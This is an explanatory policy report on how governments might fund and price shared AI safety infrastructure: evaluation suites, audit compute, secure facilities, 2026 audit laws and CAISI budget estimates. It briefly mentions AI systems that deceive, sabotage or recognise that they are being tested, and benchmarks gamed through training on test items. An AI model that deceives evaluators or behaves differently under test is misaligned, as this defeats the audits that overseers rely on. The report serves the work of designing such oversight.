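# Public funding for shared AI safety infrastructure: how much, on what rule, and for what

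## What is shared AI safety infrastructure?

Shared AI safety infrastructure consists of the tests, computing power, secure facilities and software tools that many developers, auditors and regulators use to check AI systems. Older industries have similar arrangements. Underwriters Laboratories, an independent testing organisation, examines consumer products for many manufacturers, who pay for certification when customers avoid goods without it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, uses the example of product testing to argue that the AI industry should invest jointly in testing infrastructure.

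The need is greatest for frontier AI, which Brundage and colleagues define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Anyone can put questions to such a system, but the company keeps its internal workings, training records and many of its test results private. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as a rigorous third-party check of a developer's claims about safety and security, and of whether its systems and practices meet the relevant standards. The auditor must have deep and secure access to non-public information. They judged at the end of 2025 that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist, although a growing field of outside testing did.

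### The parts

An evaluation suite is a set of tasks with a scoring method. A tester gives the AI system each task, a program or a human marker scores the result, and the total is used to measure what the system can do or how safely it behaves. A suite for cyber risk might contain a hundred pieces of software with known flaws, and the score would be how many of them the system exploits. Outside testing today mostly measures capabilities of this kind and, increasingly, propensities, such as a tendency to deceive. Comparatively little of it examines how AI companies manage risk.

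Audit compute is the computing power an outside auditor needs to run and analyse tests. Large models run on specialised processors, and every answer uses processor time. A task that the system does alone may involve hundreds of steps, and testers repeat it because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The auditor depends on the developer for processor time if the model stays on the developer's machines, but needs processors elsewhere if given a copy of the model.

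Secure facilities are the rooms and software that let an auditor examine a confidential model without taking a copy. They mainly protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model. One method, which Brundage and colleagues borrow from other industries, is to show sensitive material only to some members of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Another is to have an AI system summarise documents that are too sensitive to hand over. In principle, software can prevent the auditor from copying the weights while also hiding the test questions from the developer.

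Audit tools are the remaining software, guides and databases that auditors use, such as a program that runs a suite and stores the answers, or a public register of past AI incidents. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, collected 390 tools, sorted them into seven stages of an audit and interviewed 35 practitioners at 24 organisations. They found many tools for evaluating systems and managing standards, but far fewer for discovering harms, communicating results and pressing for changes afterwards. The practitioners often adapted existing tools or built their own from scratch. The collection ended in September 2023 and covers audits of online platforms and automated decision systems as well as large models, so its counts are out of date and not specific to large models. The finding that practitioners built their own tools is more useful, because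 it suggests that auditors were paying separately for things they could have shared. Some of those tools fitted one team's way of working, though, so sharing would not have saved all of the effort.

### One audit, from request to report

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a new frontier model, and an insurer will cover the company only if an outside auditor has checked the model's safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

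The audit starts with a contract that sets its scope and timetable, the auditor's access, and what the auditor may publish. Companies now negotiate these contracts case by case and rarely disclose the terms, which gives them substantial influence over the result. Meanwhile, the auditor decides which kinds of attack to look for by consulting an incident database, the first shared tool used in the audit.

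The next element is model access, which is how much of the system the auditor may inspect. Most outside evaluators have only black-box access, which means they can send questions and see answers, as any customer can. This auditor asks for more, including the reasoning the model writes before it answers and the company's internal documents on its safeguards. Government institutes have tested this level of access in a few collaborations. Because the material is confidential, the auditor reads it in a secure facility.

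Then the auditor runs the evaluation suite. Suppose it has 200 tasks and the auditor attempts each one ten times with the safeguards on and ten times with them off. That makes 4,000 runs. If each run occupies one processor for two hours, the audit needs 8,000 processor-hours before anyone analyses the results. These numbers are illustrative, and real audits vary enormously. Specialists also attack the safeguards by hand, which is called red-teaming, and the results depend a good deal on the attacker's skill.

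To interpret a score, the auditor reads records of the runs to see whether a failure reflects a limit of the model or a broken task, and whether the model showed signs of recognising that it was being tested. Software that searches thousands of records is valuable here, though it uses more computing power. The auditor may also interview staff, because the danger from a bad test result depends partly on what the company does about it.

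Brundage and colleagues recommend that the company then be allowed to correct factual errors but not to unduly influence the conclusions. The report sets out what the auditor examined, how much confidence the findings deserve, the reasoning and the recommendations. The company's board and executives receive the full text, as do regulators in some cases, and others read a summary or a redacted version. The auditor should also state the conditions under which each finding holds, because a change to the model or to the software around it can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks. When the company updates the model, the auditor can reuse the same suite, facility and tools, but the 8,000 processor-hours have been used up.

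### Public goods, rivalry and excludability

Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less of it for others. They call it excludable if the owner can stop people from using it, such as those who have not paid. A loaf of bread is rival and excludable. A public good is neither. The usual example is a lighthouse beam, which guides every passing ship whether or not the ship's owner helped pay for it. The parts of an audit differ in how rival and excludable they are.

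| Part | Rival? | Excludable? |
|---|---|---|
| Published evaluation suite | No, but it loses value as developers train on it | Hardly |
| Secret evaluation suite | No, as long as it stays secret | Yes |
| Audit compute | Yes | Yes |
| Secure facility | Only when it is full | Yes |
| Openly licensed audit tool | No | Hardly |
| Published audit report | No | Hardly |

The published suite comes closest to the textbook public good, but it becomes less reliable when models train on it. Developers train models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and a published test can end up in that text together with its answers. The model then scores well because it has seen the questions. Testers call this contamination, and Brundage and colleagues list it among the weaknesses of current testing. It may happen by accident, or a developer may train on the test deliberately. Either way, the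 suite no longer gives an accurate measurement of that model for anyone who uses it later. A hundred auditors can use a published test on the same day without interfering with one another, but over a few years contamination makes the test unreliable and somebody has to pay for a new one.

Keeping a test suite secret slows the wear, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the suite for mistakes. Whoever holds the suite must either run it for everyone else or decide whom to trust with a copy. A common compromise is to publish a sample of the tasks and keep the rest secret.

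Computing power is different, because an auditor with 24,000 processor-hours a month can carry out only three audits of the size described above, and a fourth client has to wait. Audit compute is therefore a private good in the economist's sense, whoever pays for it. A government might still have reason to buy it, because a published finding is a public good. The case for public funding is weaker when only the auditor and the client see the report.

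### Who runs it now

Governments run safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI systems. The best known are the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. Both have tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers fixed problems the institutes found. Non-profit evaluators do similar work. One of them, METR, reviewed the developer Anthropic's assessment of the risk of sabotage by its own models. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first real audits, at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. University researchers study methods and build tests and tools, many of them free to use.

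The developers have the models and the most computing power, and they run their own evaluations. OpenAI and Anthropic have also assessed each other's systems. An outside evaluator depends on these companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money, which makes unfavorable findings awkward to report.

Opinions differ on who should audit AI systems in the long run. Brundage and colleagues want mostly private auditors under public oversight. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to keep up with the industry, and that a state monopoly on auditing would concentrate too much power in one institution. Many of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems or would like to audit them, so they have some stake in this answer, though governments do find it hard to recruit. Shared infrastructure is useful under either arrangement, because private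 auditors need tests, processors and a secure place to work just as public ones do, and ten private auditors who each build their own will spend more on them than one institute would.

The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* proposes a research consortium. The government would pay for staff and administration, companies would contribute model access, computing credits and engineering expertise, and universities would provide researchers and facilities. This arrangement would suit research on methods, but audits would still depend on computing power supplied by the companies being audited.

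### The audit rules of 2026

Illinois became the first American state to require annual outside audits of frontier AI developers' safety practices when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on July 6, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. A handful of companies meet both thresholds, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). Starting January 1, 2028, these companies must hire independent third parties to audit their compliance every year and must publish a redacted summary of the findings (Hunton, *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, 2026).

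While the bill was before the legislature, TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, complained that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards or certification. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. His answer addresses a shortage of auditors, but TechNet was objecting to the lack of agreed ways to measure safety, which hiring an accounting firm does not provide.

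California followed on September 9, 2026 with two laws about AI auditors. Assembly Bill 1405 sets up a public registry, and from January 1, 2029 only registered auditors may audit the internal controls that AI companies need to comply with state law. Senate Bill 813 creates a voluntary credential, the "independent verification organization", for auditors who can show expertise in assessing AI risks. Neither law requires companies to get an audit, but SB 813 makes an audit relevant evidence in later lawsuits over harm from an AI system, which gives companies a reason to buy one. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) describes an executive order of September 18 that moved the opening of the registry and the criteria for the credential into 2027. The order also set a deadline of November 16, 2026 for advice on stationing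 verifiers inside frontier companies. Stationing them there would require separate secure facilities.

The federal government has taken a different approach. In late September, executives of the leading AI companies met President Trump in Washington and endorsed a federal vision that, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026), favours self-regulation. Six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on September 29. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported that month in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

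These measures create work for auditors but provide little or no public money for what auditors use. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) appropriates no money and lets a verification organisation charge market rates to the company it assesses, provided that the payment does not depend on the result. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registration fees under the other California law go into a fund that the legislature may spend only on administering that law. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimate that enrolling auditors and handling complaints about them would cost $5 million to $10 million a year under an earlier version of the scheme. In Illinois the developer hires the auditor, and it is unclear whether the state has set money aside for its own part in the system. The White House accord could not have created a budget,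 since only Congress can appropriate federal funds.

A government that wanted to pay for shared infrastructure would have to decide how large the budget should be over time and how to divide it each year. The budget could be either a constant percentage of the AI industry's output or a percentage that changes as the industry grows and its systems become more capable. Each year's money would have to be divided among tests, which many people can use until they wear out; processor time, which serves one audit at a time; and auditors, who need both.

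## Why should the public pay for it?

Three arguments support spending public money on shared safety infrastructure. Private producers build fewer good tests than society needs, because most of the benefit goes to people who never pay them. An unsafe AI system can injure people who have no dealings with the company that made it, so the company has too little reason to prevent the injury. And an auditor who depends on a company for income has a reason to overlook its faults. A government could accept one of these arguments and reject the others. The arguments also support different purchases, so one that justifies paying for tests may not justify paying for processors.

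### Too few good tests

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, present the argument about tests as a formal model. (A benchmark is an evaluation suite that people use to compare systems.) Each AI system has a true quality q, which nobody can observe directly. The public sees only a score s:

s = q + ξ + ε/B

Here ξ is bias, a predictable gap between score and quality that arises, for example, when a developer has trained the system on the test questions. The term ε is random noise, and B is the test's validity. The noise is divided by B, so halving B doubles the typical random error. Suppose a good test's score is usually within two points of a system's true quality. At half the validity, the score is usually within four points, and a regulator can no longer reliably rank two systems whose quality differs by five points.

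Validity depends on the individual tasks. A task is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best current systems, since a task that every system solves, or that none can solve, does not help to rank them. A task is also worth less if developers or their systems already know it. Esposito and Zhang multiply its contribution by 1 − z, where z measures how far it is already known, from 0 to 1. If only 20 of a suite's 100 equally weighted tasks are of the right difficulty, and each of those has a z of 0.5, the suite is worth about as much as ten tasks of that difficulty with a z of 0, although all 100 still count towards the published score.

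A test therefore becomes less useful over time even if nobody cheats. Systems passed human performance on SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, within eighteen months of its release. Somebody then has to write harder tasks, and Esposito and Zhang assume that each increase in difficulty adds more to the cost than the last. Few people know a field deeply, have a sense of how AI systems fail, and can design a fair question. Ordinary annotators cannot replace them, however many are hired.

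The evidence comes from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation work. The data cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. After adjusting for field, credentials and experience, the premium over their usual pay was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. Hard evaluation work evidently costs more, but the data don't show whether its cost accelerates as AI improves, because they compare tasks on a single platform and include training work as well as testing. If AI systems can help to write and check hard tasks, the cost may rise more slowly than assumed in the model.

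The last part of the model concerns how much to invest. Let I be investment in validity, V(B) the value of validity to society and C(I) the cost. A planner acting for society would keep investing until the last unit adds as much value as it costs:

V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

A private producer receives only a fraction α of the social value, so it stops when

α × V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

Regulators, customers, researchers and rival companies read the published scores without paying and get the rest of the value. Since α is below 1 and each further unit of validity is worth less than the last, the producer stops improving validity too early.

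Esposito and Zhang give no numerical example, so the numbers here are illustrative. Each new hard task adds one unit of validity. The first task is worth about $200,000 to society, and each further task is worth $2,000 less than the one before. The first task costs $2,000, the second $4,000 and so on, because the producer hires the cheapest suitable experts first. In thousands of dollars, the planner's condition is 200 − 2I = 2I, which gives 50 tasks. For a producer with an α of 0.25, the condition is 0.25 × (200 − 2I) = 2I, which gives 20. The 30 tasks the producer leaves out would have been worth $1.8 million more than they cost.

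| Share of value the producer captures (α) | Tasks commissioned | Spending | Net value lost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | $2.50 million | none |
| 0.9 | 47 | $2.24 million | $0.01 million |
| 0.5 | 33 | $1.11 million | $0.56 million |
| 0.25 | 20 | $0.40 million | $1.80 million |
| 0.05 | 5 | $0.02 million | $4.09 million |

The result depends heavily on α. A producer that captures nine-tenths of the value comes within three tasks of the ideal, so public money would hardly help. If the producer captures only one-twentieth, society loses most of the possible $5 million in net value. Esposito and Zhang list the value of α as an open question. It is presumably close to zero for a university team that gives its test away, and higher for a company that sells test results to banks. Rising costs make the shortfall proportionally larger. If better AI systems double the cost of every task,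 the planner wants about 33 tasks and the producer with an α of 0.25 commissions about 11, which is a third of the ideal instead of two-fifths.

Esposito and Zhang recommend that test producers keep live tasks secret but publish how they choose, check and retire them. In their model, revealing the tasks makes a test wear out faster, while publishing the procedures makes the producer more accountable and improves the replacement tasks. A secret test is excludable, which fits awkwardly with their description of benchmarks as public goods. As with audit reports, the case for public money then depends on whether everyone can read the results.

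### Harm to people outside the sale

A company that sells an AI system weighs the cost of a precaution against its own likely losses. If someone uses the system to carry out a cyberattack, the victims may not be the company's customers, and their losses count in its decision only if a court or public anger makes it pay.

Courts cannot collect more than a company owns. Suppose a company has $10 billion in assets and its system has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $100 million. If $300 million of testing would reveal the danger in time to prevent it, the testing is worth its price to society but not to the company. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Insurance only partly solves the problem, since Trout (2025) puts the upper limit of commercial insurability at $20 billion in *When Does Regulation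 by Insurance Work?* Trout adds that a government may rescue an AI company it considers vital to the economy or to national security, and a company that expects a rescue has less to fear from a disaster.

This is a strong argument for making companies take more care, but it does not show that taxpayers should pay. A government could order the tests and bill the company, or raise the money through a levy on the industry. General taxation is easier to defend when the government cannot bill anyone, as with a foreign developer that has no local assets. It is also easier to defend when the government wants the results for its own use, such as warning power companies about a new kind of attack.

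Customers may also demand safer systems without government help. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market in which one company provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the model gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a fine. The provider first decides how much safety training to buy, then bargains with each agency over the fee. Each agency may add its own training before they compete for customers.

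Tsoy finds that the agencies generally buy more safety training than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because part of each agency's gain comes at its rivals' expense. If the market is competitive enough, they also buy more than would maximise the sum of combined profit and consumers' gains from trade. This happens when γ²(m − 1) + γ is greater than 2, where m is the number of agencies and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily customers can substitute one agency's service for another's. It takes at least three agencies when γ is 0.9 and at least eight when γ is 0.5.

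The provider, however, may invest too little. Its training improves the model for every agency, but it recovers only what it can obtain through the fee. When agencies pay by subscription, the provider's bargaining power works much like α in Esposito and Zhang. Suppose the provider obtains half of the gains from each bargain, and Tsoy's measure of how well its general training carries over to the agencies' own tasks is also one half. As long as the agencies still do some training themselves, the provider buys only about a quarter of the safety training that would maximise joint profit. Frontier developers are in the provider's position, so this result is less reassuring about them than about their customers.

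Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce. The main welfare measure does not directly count the harm that accidents do to consumers, and it leaves out harm to strangers entirely. The model is therefore a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks markets ignore everyday reliability, but it has little bearing on the cyberattack.

Tsoy compares three regulatory measures. Audits that enforce a minimum level of safety training do not reduce total investment and can increase it, though a very strict minimum might drive the provider out of the market. Higher fines for accidents also increase investment but cut profits. Subsidies increase both, but the regulator has to find the money, perhaps by taxing the companies that benefit. Audits and fines look cheaper because Tsoy treats them as needing no additional funds, but the analysis assumes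 perfect enforcement and a properly designed audit that costs the regulator a fixed amount. Such an audit requires tests and people to run them, and the model does not indicate how much to spend on creating one. Likewise, the agencies can pay extra for a safer model only if they can tell which model is safer. Trout notes that figures on everyday errors are easy to find, but that many commentators think business customers would struggle to evaluate the risks of a large deployment.

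### Who pays the auditor

In the early 2000s the accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while also earning millions of dollars from it in consulting fees. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) says that Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. Enron collapsed, and thousands of people lost their jobs and pensions. Koivula and Tlaie think AI testing is vulnerable in the same way. Many assessors are small organisations that may get a large part of their income from a single developer. Some of their staff may come from AI companies and still own shares in them, and others may hope to work there later. Koivula and Tlaie also cite research on financial auditing in which similar incentives biased findings in management's favour even without fraud.

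Enron is a single case, so it cannot show how often auditors ignore problems at the companies that pay them. Companies routinely pay their own financial auditors, and few of those audits end in disaster. But AI auditors may find it harder to resist pressure from clients. When a client objects to a finding, a financial auditor can point to agreed accounting standards, whereas an AI auditor has to rely much more on judgement, as TechNet complained in Illinois.

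The same pressure affects the tests. When regulators and customers rely on scores, a developer gains by influencing which tasks go into the suite, and Esposito and Zhang show that the more the scores matter, the more it gains. The developer can do this without falsifying anything, by helping decide which abilities the suite covers and when to retire tasks on which its system does badly. Private money may therefore fund too many tests that flatter developers' systems and too few that are independent.

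California's SB 813 bans payment that depends on the result, which removes the most direct incentive to please the client, but a company unhappy with its assessment can still hire a different assessor the next year. Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors and rotate them after a set period. Their plan would make assessors independent using mostly the companies' money. The Enron argument therefore supports taking the choice of auditor away from the company, and public funding is one of several ways to do that. Under public funding, however, a government that wants its national AI companies to succeed may not welcome bad news about them either.

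### Processors and secure rooms

The argument about underinvestment applies well to published tests and openly licensed tools, but not to audit compute, which is a private good whose seller captures nearly its full value, as if α were close to 1. Even if processor time is expensive, a high price alone does not mean that the market has failed. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues likewise say in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that computing power, research money and specialised staff are rival and excludable, while the knowledge that safety research produces often is not.

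The case for buying processor time with public money has to rest on harm to third parties and on independence. Third parties matter because rare failures take many runs to find, and a developer has little reason to pay for those runs if most of the damage would fall on strangers. If a system does something dangerous once in every 1,000 runs, an auditor who makes 400 runs has about a 33% chance of seeing it, and one who makes 4,000 runs has about a 98% chance. At two processor-hours a run, the larger audit takes 7,200 more processor-hours.

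Independence matters because a developer that supplies the processors for an audit, as in the consortium that the Federation of American Scientists proposed, can limit how much the auditor does. A public pool of processors would help auditors who receive a copy of the model or who need to analyse records afterwards. It would help less when the model stays on the developer's machines, because the developer would still control the hardware even if public money paid for the processor time.

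Trust is a better reason than cost for public involvement in a secure facility, because user fees might cover much of the cost. A developer is unlikely to bring its model weights into a facility that a competitor runs, and a regulator has reason to doubt findings from one that the developer controls. A public body could run the facility even if users paid for it.

### Could the industry pay together?

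Industries have sometimes built shared safety institutions themselves. Koivula and Tlaie recount that after a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865 and killed one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the first TÜV, one of the inspection bodies that now certify cars and medical devices. Boiler owners had a good reason to join because they stood to lose their own buildings and workers.

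Trout would use insurance to give AI companies a similar reason to fund shared safety research. This research has high upfront costs and competitors can copy the results, so no single company does enough of it. A law could require the leading developers to insure against catastrophic accidents, preferably through a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its policyholders. The mutual would pay less in claims if its members had fewer accidents, so it would have a reason to fund research that all of them could use. In effect, the law would force the companies into a joint research venture. Trout expects this venture to favour work on evaluating dangerous capabilities and controlling untrustworthy AI agents, which overlaps with what shared infrastructure provides.

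The precedent is American nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. The industry's mutual insurer sells policies only to members of the institute, and the inspections affect their premiums. Trout regards this as an unusually successful case of self-regulation but admits that it depended on a federal regulator with the power to revoke licences. The operators also had liability insurance from a conventional insurer before the accident, which did not prevent it.

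Even if the scheme worked, it would leave gaps. Trout does not expect insurers to pay for speculative new ways of building AI that are unrelated to their clients' existing products, and says that public research grants "remain essential". Insurers have sometimes helped clients to hide damaging information or to satisfy a checklist instead of reducing harm. A mutual would have good reason to share its tests with members but less reason to publish the results. It would also be owned by the companies it examined, so its independence would again be in question. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, although the company did not fund the research. The proposal could reduce what the public pays for tests, but only after a legislature had passed a carefully designed mandate.

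### Would public money replace private money?

A government that pays for 30 new tasks may raise the total by fewer than 30. In the illustrative case, a private producer with an α of 0.25 commissions 20 tasks without government funding. If the government commissions 30 first and the producer has its own separate supply of experts, the producer still commissions 14 more. The total rises from 20 to 44, an increase of 24.

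The result is much worse if the government and the producer hire from the same small group of experts. Once the government has taken the 30 cheapest tasks, the next one costs $62,000, and the producer would gain less than $35,000 from it, so the producer commissions nothing. The 30 publicly funded tasks then add only ten to the total, and the government has to pay for all 50 tasks to reach the ideal number. Esposito and Zhang stress how scarce the experts are, so their own account suggests that displacement could be substantial.

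Tsoy's agencies behave in a similar way. As the provider does more useful safety training, each agency cuts its own training by the same amount until it does none. Total safety never falls, but it rises only once the provider passes the level the agencies would have reached alone. Tsoy does not model a government in the provider's place, so this is only an analogy. Blomquist and colleagues have a different worry, which could arise even without public spending, that companies may do less research if they have to share their safety advances while bearing the cost.

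None of these works measures how much private spending on AI testing public money has displaced, and the size of the effect remains uncertain. How much displacement matters also depends on what the money is for. If the aim is more tests, public money that only replaces private spending is wasted. But when the public pays to make testing independent, the money is meant to replace the developer's payment, and a publicly funded audit may be worth having even if the number of audits stays the same.

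### Free-riding between countries

Countries, like companies, can leave the spending to one another. If one country pays for a method that makes AI systems safer, people elsewhere benefit too, so their governments may decide to contribute nothing. Blomquist and colleagues ask whether AI safety is a global public good, meaning one whose benefits cross borders, such as a stable climate or the eradication of a disease.

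In the earlier example, a national government would be a producer with a larger α. A country that enjoyed half of the worldwide benefit would commission 33 of the 50 tasks, which is more than a company would but still too few. Blomquist and colleagues also use the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a privileged group, an actor with enough at stake to provide a public good even if no one else contributes. The United States might fund tests on this basis, and other countries could use them, but the United States would probably choose tests for the dangers that worried it most.

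Global public goods are supplied in different ways. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that safety standards need contributions from many countries, while a technical breakthrough needs only one success that everybody can copy. Basic monitoring is only as good as it is in the worst-protected country. A published evaluation suite resembles the breakthrough, since one good suite can serve the world, and ten governments would duplicate work if each built its own. It is harder for one secret suite to serve the world, because other countries have to trust whoever holds it.

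Blomquist and colleagues have serious doubts about the framing, and they do not recommend specific policies. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and states that build the most powerful systems may escape blame for neglecting it. Poorer countries may see safety requirements as a barrier to their development, especially if they had no part in writing them.

Another concern is capability spillover, the extent to which safety work makes AI systems more capable. A state may refuse to share a safety method that would also help a rival build stronger systems. Blomquist and colleagues think that testing protocols and monitoring tools can mostly be separated from capabilities work, except for evaluations that themselves require sophisticated AI reasoning. A government could share the simpler tests abroad with little risk, but it might be least willing to share tests for the most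 advanced systems.

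## What does it cost to build and run?

There are two ways to estimate what shared safety infrastructure costs. The first adds up an institution's spending on staff, computing power and buildings. This gives tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year, far less than the percentages of GDP that some writers would spend on AI risk as a whole. The second multiplies the price of a single test by the number of tests. It gives much lower figures than the first, mostly because published test costs leave out salaries.

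### What governments spend now

CAISI, the American safety institute, received $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that argues for a larger CAISI, puts CAISI's 2026 operating budget at about $15 million. The extra $5 million is half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for technology projects, which CAISI is spreading over fiscal 2025 and 2026. None of the loan will be left for 2027, so without an increase the budget would fall back to $10 million.

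For fiscal 2027, the White House requested $27 million for CAISI: an $11 million base and $16 million for rapid testing of frontier systems, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. According to the Institute for Progress, officials prepared the request before the release of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were much better than earlier models at carrying out cyberattacks on their own. The same budget would cut $993 million from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, according to FedScoop's *White House sets $75.7B topline IT budget for fiscal 2027*. Congress has largely ignored earlier proposals to cut NIST.

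The request still needs an appropriation, and the Senate bill that would fund NIST, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), is a committee draft. The committee's accompanying *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST in general terms. It recommends $81 billion for all the agencies in the bill, so the amounts under discussion for CAISI are well under 1% of the total.

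A separate bill, H.R. 9363, would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year, which Congress would still have to appropriate. The House science committee advanced it on June 25, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told a hearing in July that the real need would be "closer to $100 million a year". He had withdrawn an amendment for that amount because he thought nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. His figure is a supporter's informed guess, with no breakdown.

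Britain started with more money, £100 million (about $125 million) for its AISI, according to *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists memo that proposes a much larger CAISI. The memo also puts CAISI's budget at roughly a tenth of the British AISI's. If that ratio is based on the initial £100 million, it compares one year of American spending with a start-up fund that may have lasted longer.

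The Institute for Progress calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on its national AI institute if it spent the same fraction of its government budget as Britain does. This is a poor guide to need, because the cost of writing an evaluation suite does not depend on the size of the country that pays for it. A richer country can afford more tests, but it does not need seven times as many to examine the same models. Both proposals use Britain as their benchmark rather than the EU AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees general-purpose AI models. The Office also enforces a law, so only the part of its budget spent on testing would be comparable.

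### How the $84 million estimate is built

The Institute for Progress estimated how many people CAISI would need for each task that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gives it. The Institute consulted members of leading evaluation organisations and compared CAISI's staffing with that of similar bodies, including the British AISI.

| Item | Cost a year |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
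| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million |
| Support staff, overhead, contracts and computing power | about $32 million |
| Total | $84 million |

Nearly all of this cost is staff. The estimate uses a salary of $195,200, close to the top of the ordinary federal pay scale, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and the other costs of employing someone at NIST. That comes to about $350,000 a person, so the first four rows cover about 150 people. The Institute then adds support staff and a further 10% for overhead. Contracts are 10% of the resulting sum, and computing power is 8%.

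At these rates, a budget of $84 million would include about $5.7 million for computing power, $7.1 million for contracts and $65 million for the salaries and employment costs of about 185 people. The rates do not quite reproduce that total, because the Institute's ratio of one support worker for every six to ten technical staff would bring the budget to between $74 million and $79 million. In its summary, the Institute also describes $84 million as the least CAISI would need, but in its appendix it describes the same amount as an upper figure. The estimate is good enough to show that CAISI would need several times its present budget, but not to choose between $75 million and $90 million.

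The estimate omits some costs and may understate others. It has no separate line for a building where CAISI could hold a developer's model weights. The Institute expects other agencies to share the work on chemical, biological and nuclear tests, so part of the cost would appear in their budgets. Using the same salary for all staff understates the cost of senior researchers, although it overstates the cost of administrators.

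The most doubtful assumption is that evaluations, once built, "can run for many years before needing major updates". The Institute therefore expects to move engineers from building tests to other work, such as running them, once the first wave is complete. But AI systems passed human performance on SuperGLUE within eighteen months. A test for a fixed danger, such as whether a model can explain how to make a particular pathogen, might last longer than a general test of ability. If most tests become outdated as quickly as SuperGLUE did, the engineers will have to keep building replacements, and CAISI will need other people to run the tests.

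The Institute also estimates that a limited version of CAISI would cost $26 million. It would run its core tests on new American and foreign models and write basic standards, but would do little work with industry or other governments. The White House request of $27 million would just cover this.

### What a secure centre adds

A Federation of American Scientists memo proposes a centre called CAISI+, which would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. The memo came out of a fellowship programme that helps people promote policy ideas, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has republished a summary (IAPS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*). Both organisations advocate the spending.

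CAISI+ would have 80 to 150 technical staff. Of all employees, 40–60% would do research, 25–35% would do security work such as red-teaming, and most of the rest would work on policy and support. If four-fifths of employees are technical, the centre would have 100 to 190 people. At $350,000 each, they would cost about $35–66 million a year, which is roughly half the operating budget or a little less. The rest of the budget would have to cover computing, the secure site, outside research and emergency work.

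Computing hardware accounts for little of the set-up cost. The Federation cites an estimate that a secure cluster for evaluations would need only 128 to 512 advanced processors, while Meta used 16,000 to train Llama 3.1 405B. Even at $100,000 per processor, a deliberately high figure that includes its share of servers and networking, 512 would cost $51 million, a third of the lower set-up estimate.

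Security is probably the main reason for the rest. Some tests require the centre to hold a model's weights, which foreign governments would have good reason to steal. The Federation wants a site that has no connection to outside networks and meets Security Level 5, the highest level in a scheme from the research organisation RAND. It cites the consultancy Gladstone AI for the view that no existing data centre or AI laboratory is secure enough, so reaching this level would take new research as well as construction. Because nobody has built such a site, the cost could easily fall outside the estimated range.

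Spread over ten years, the set-up cost adds $16–28 million a year, bringing the proposal's total to about $83–183 million a year. The Federation would reduce this by building in stages and by running less sensitive tests on computers at the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Using those computers would save CAISI+ money, but the laboratories would still have to pay for them. Officials would have to decide early because a secure site takes a long time to build, and the Federation's timetable does not start construction until 12 to 18 months after the project begins.

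| Budget for the American institute | Amount a year | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 appropriation | $10 million | Congress |
| Fiscal 2026 with half of the loan | $15 million | Institute for Progress, advocate |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million | House science committee |
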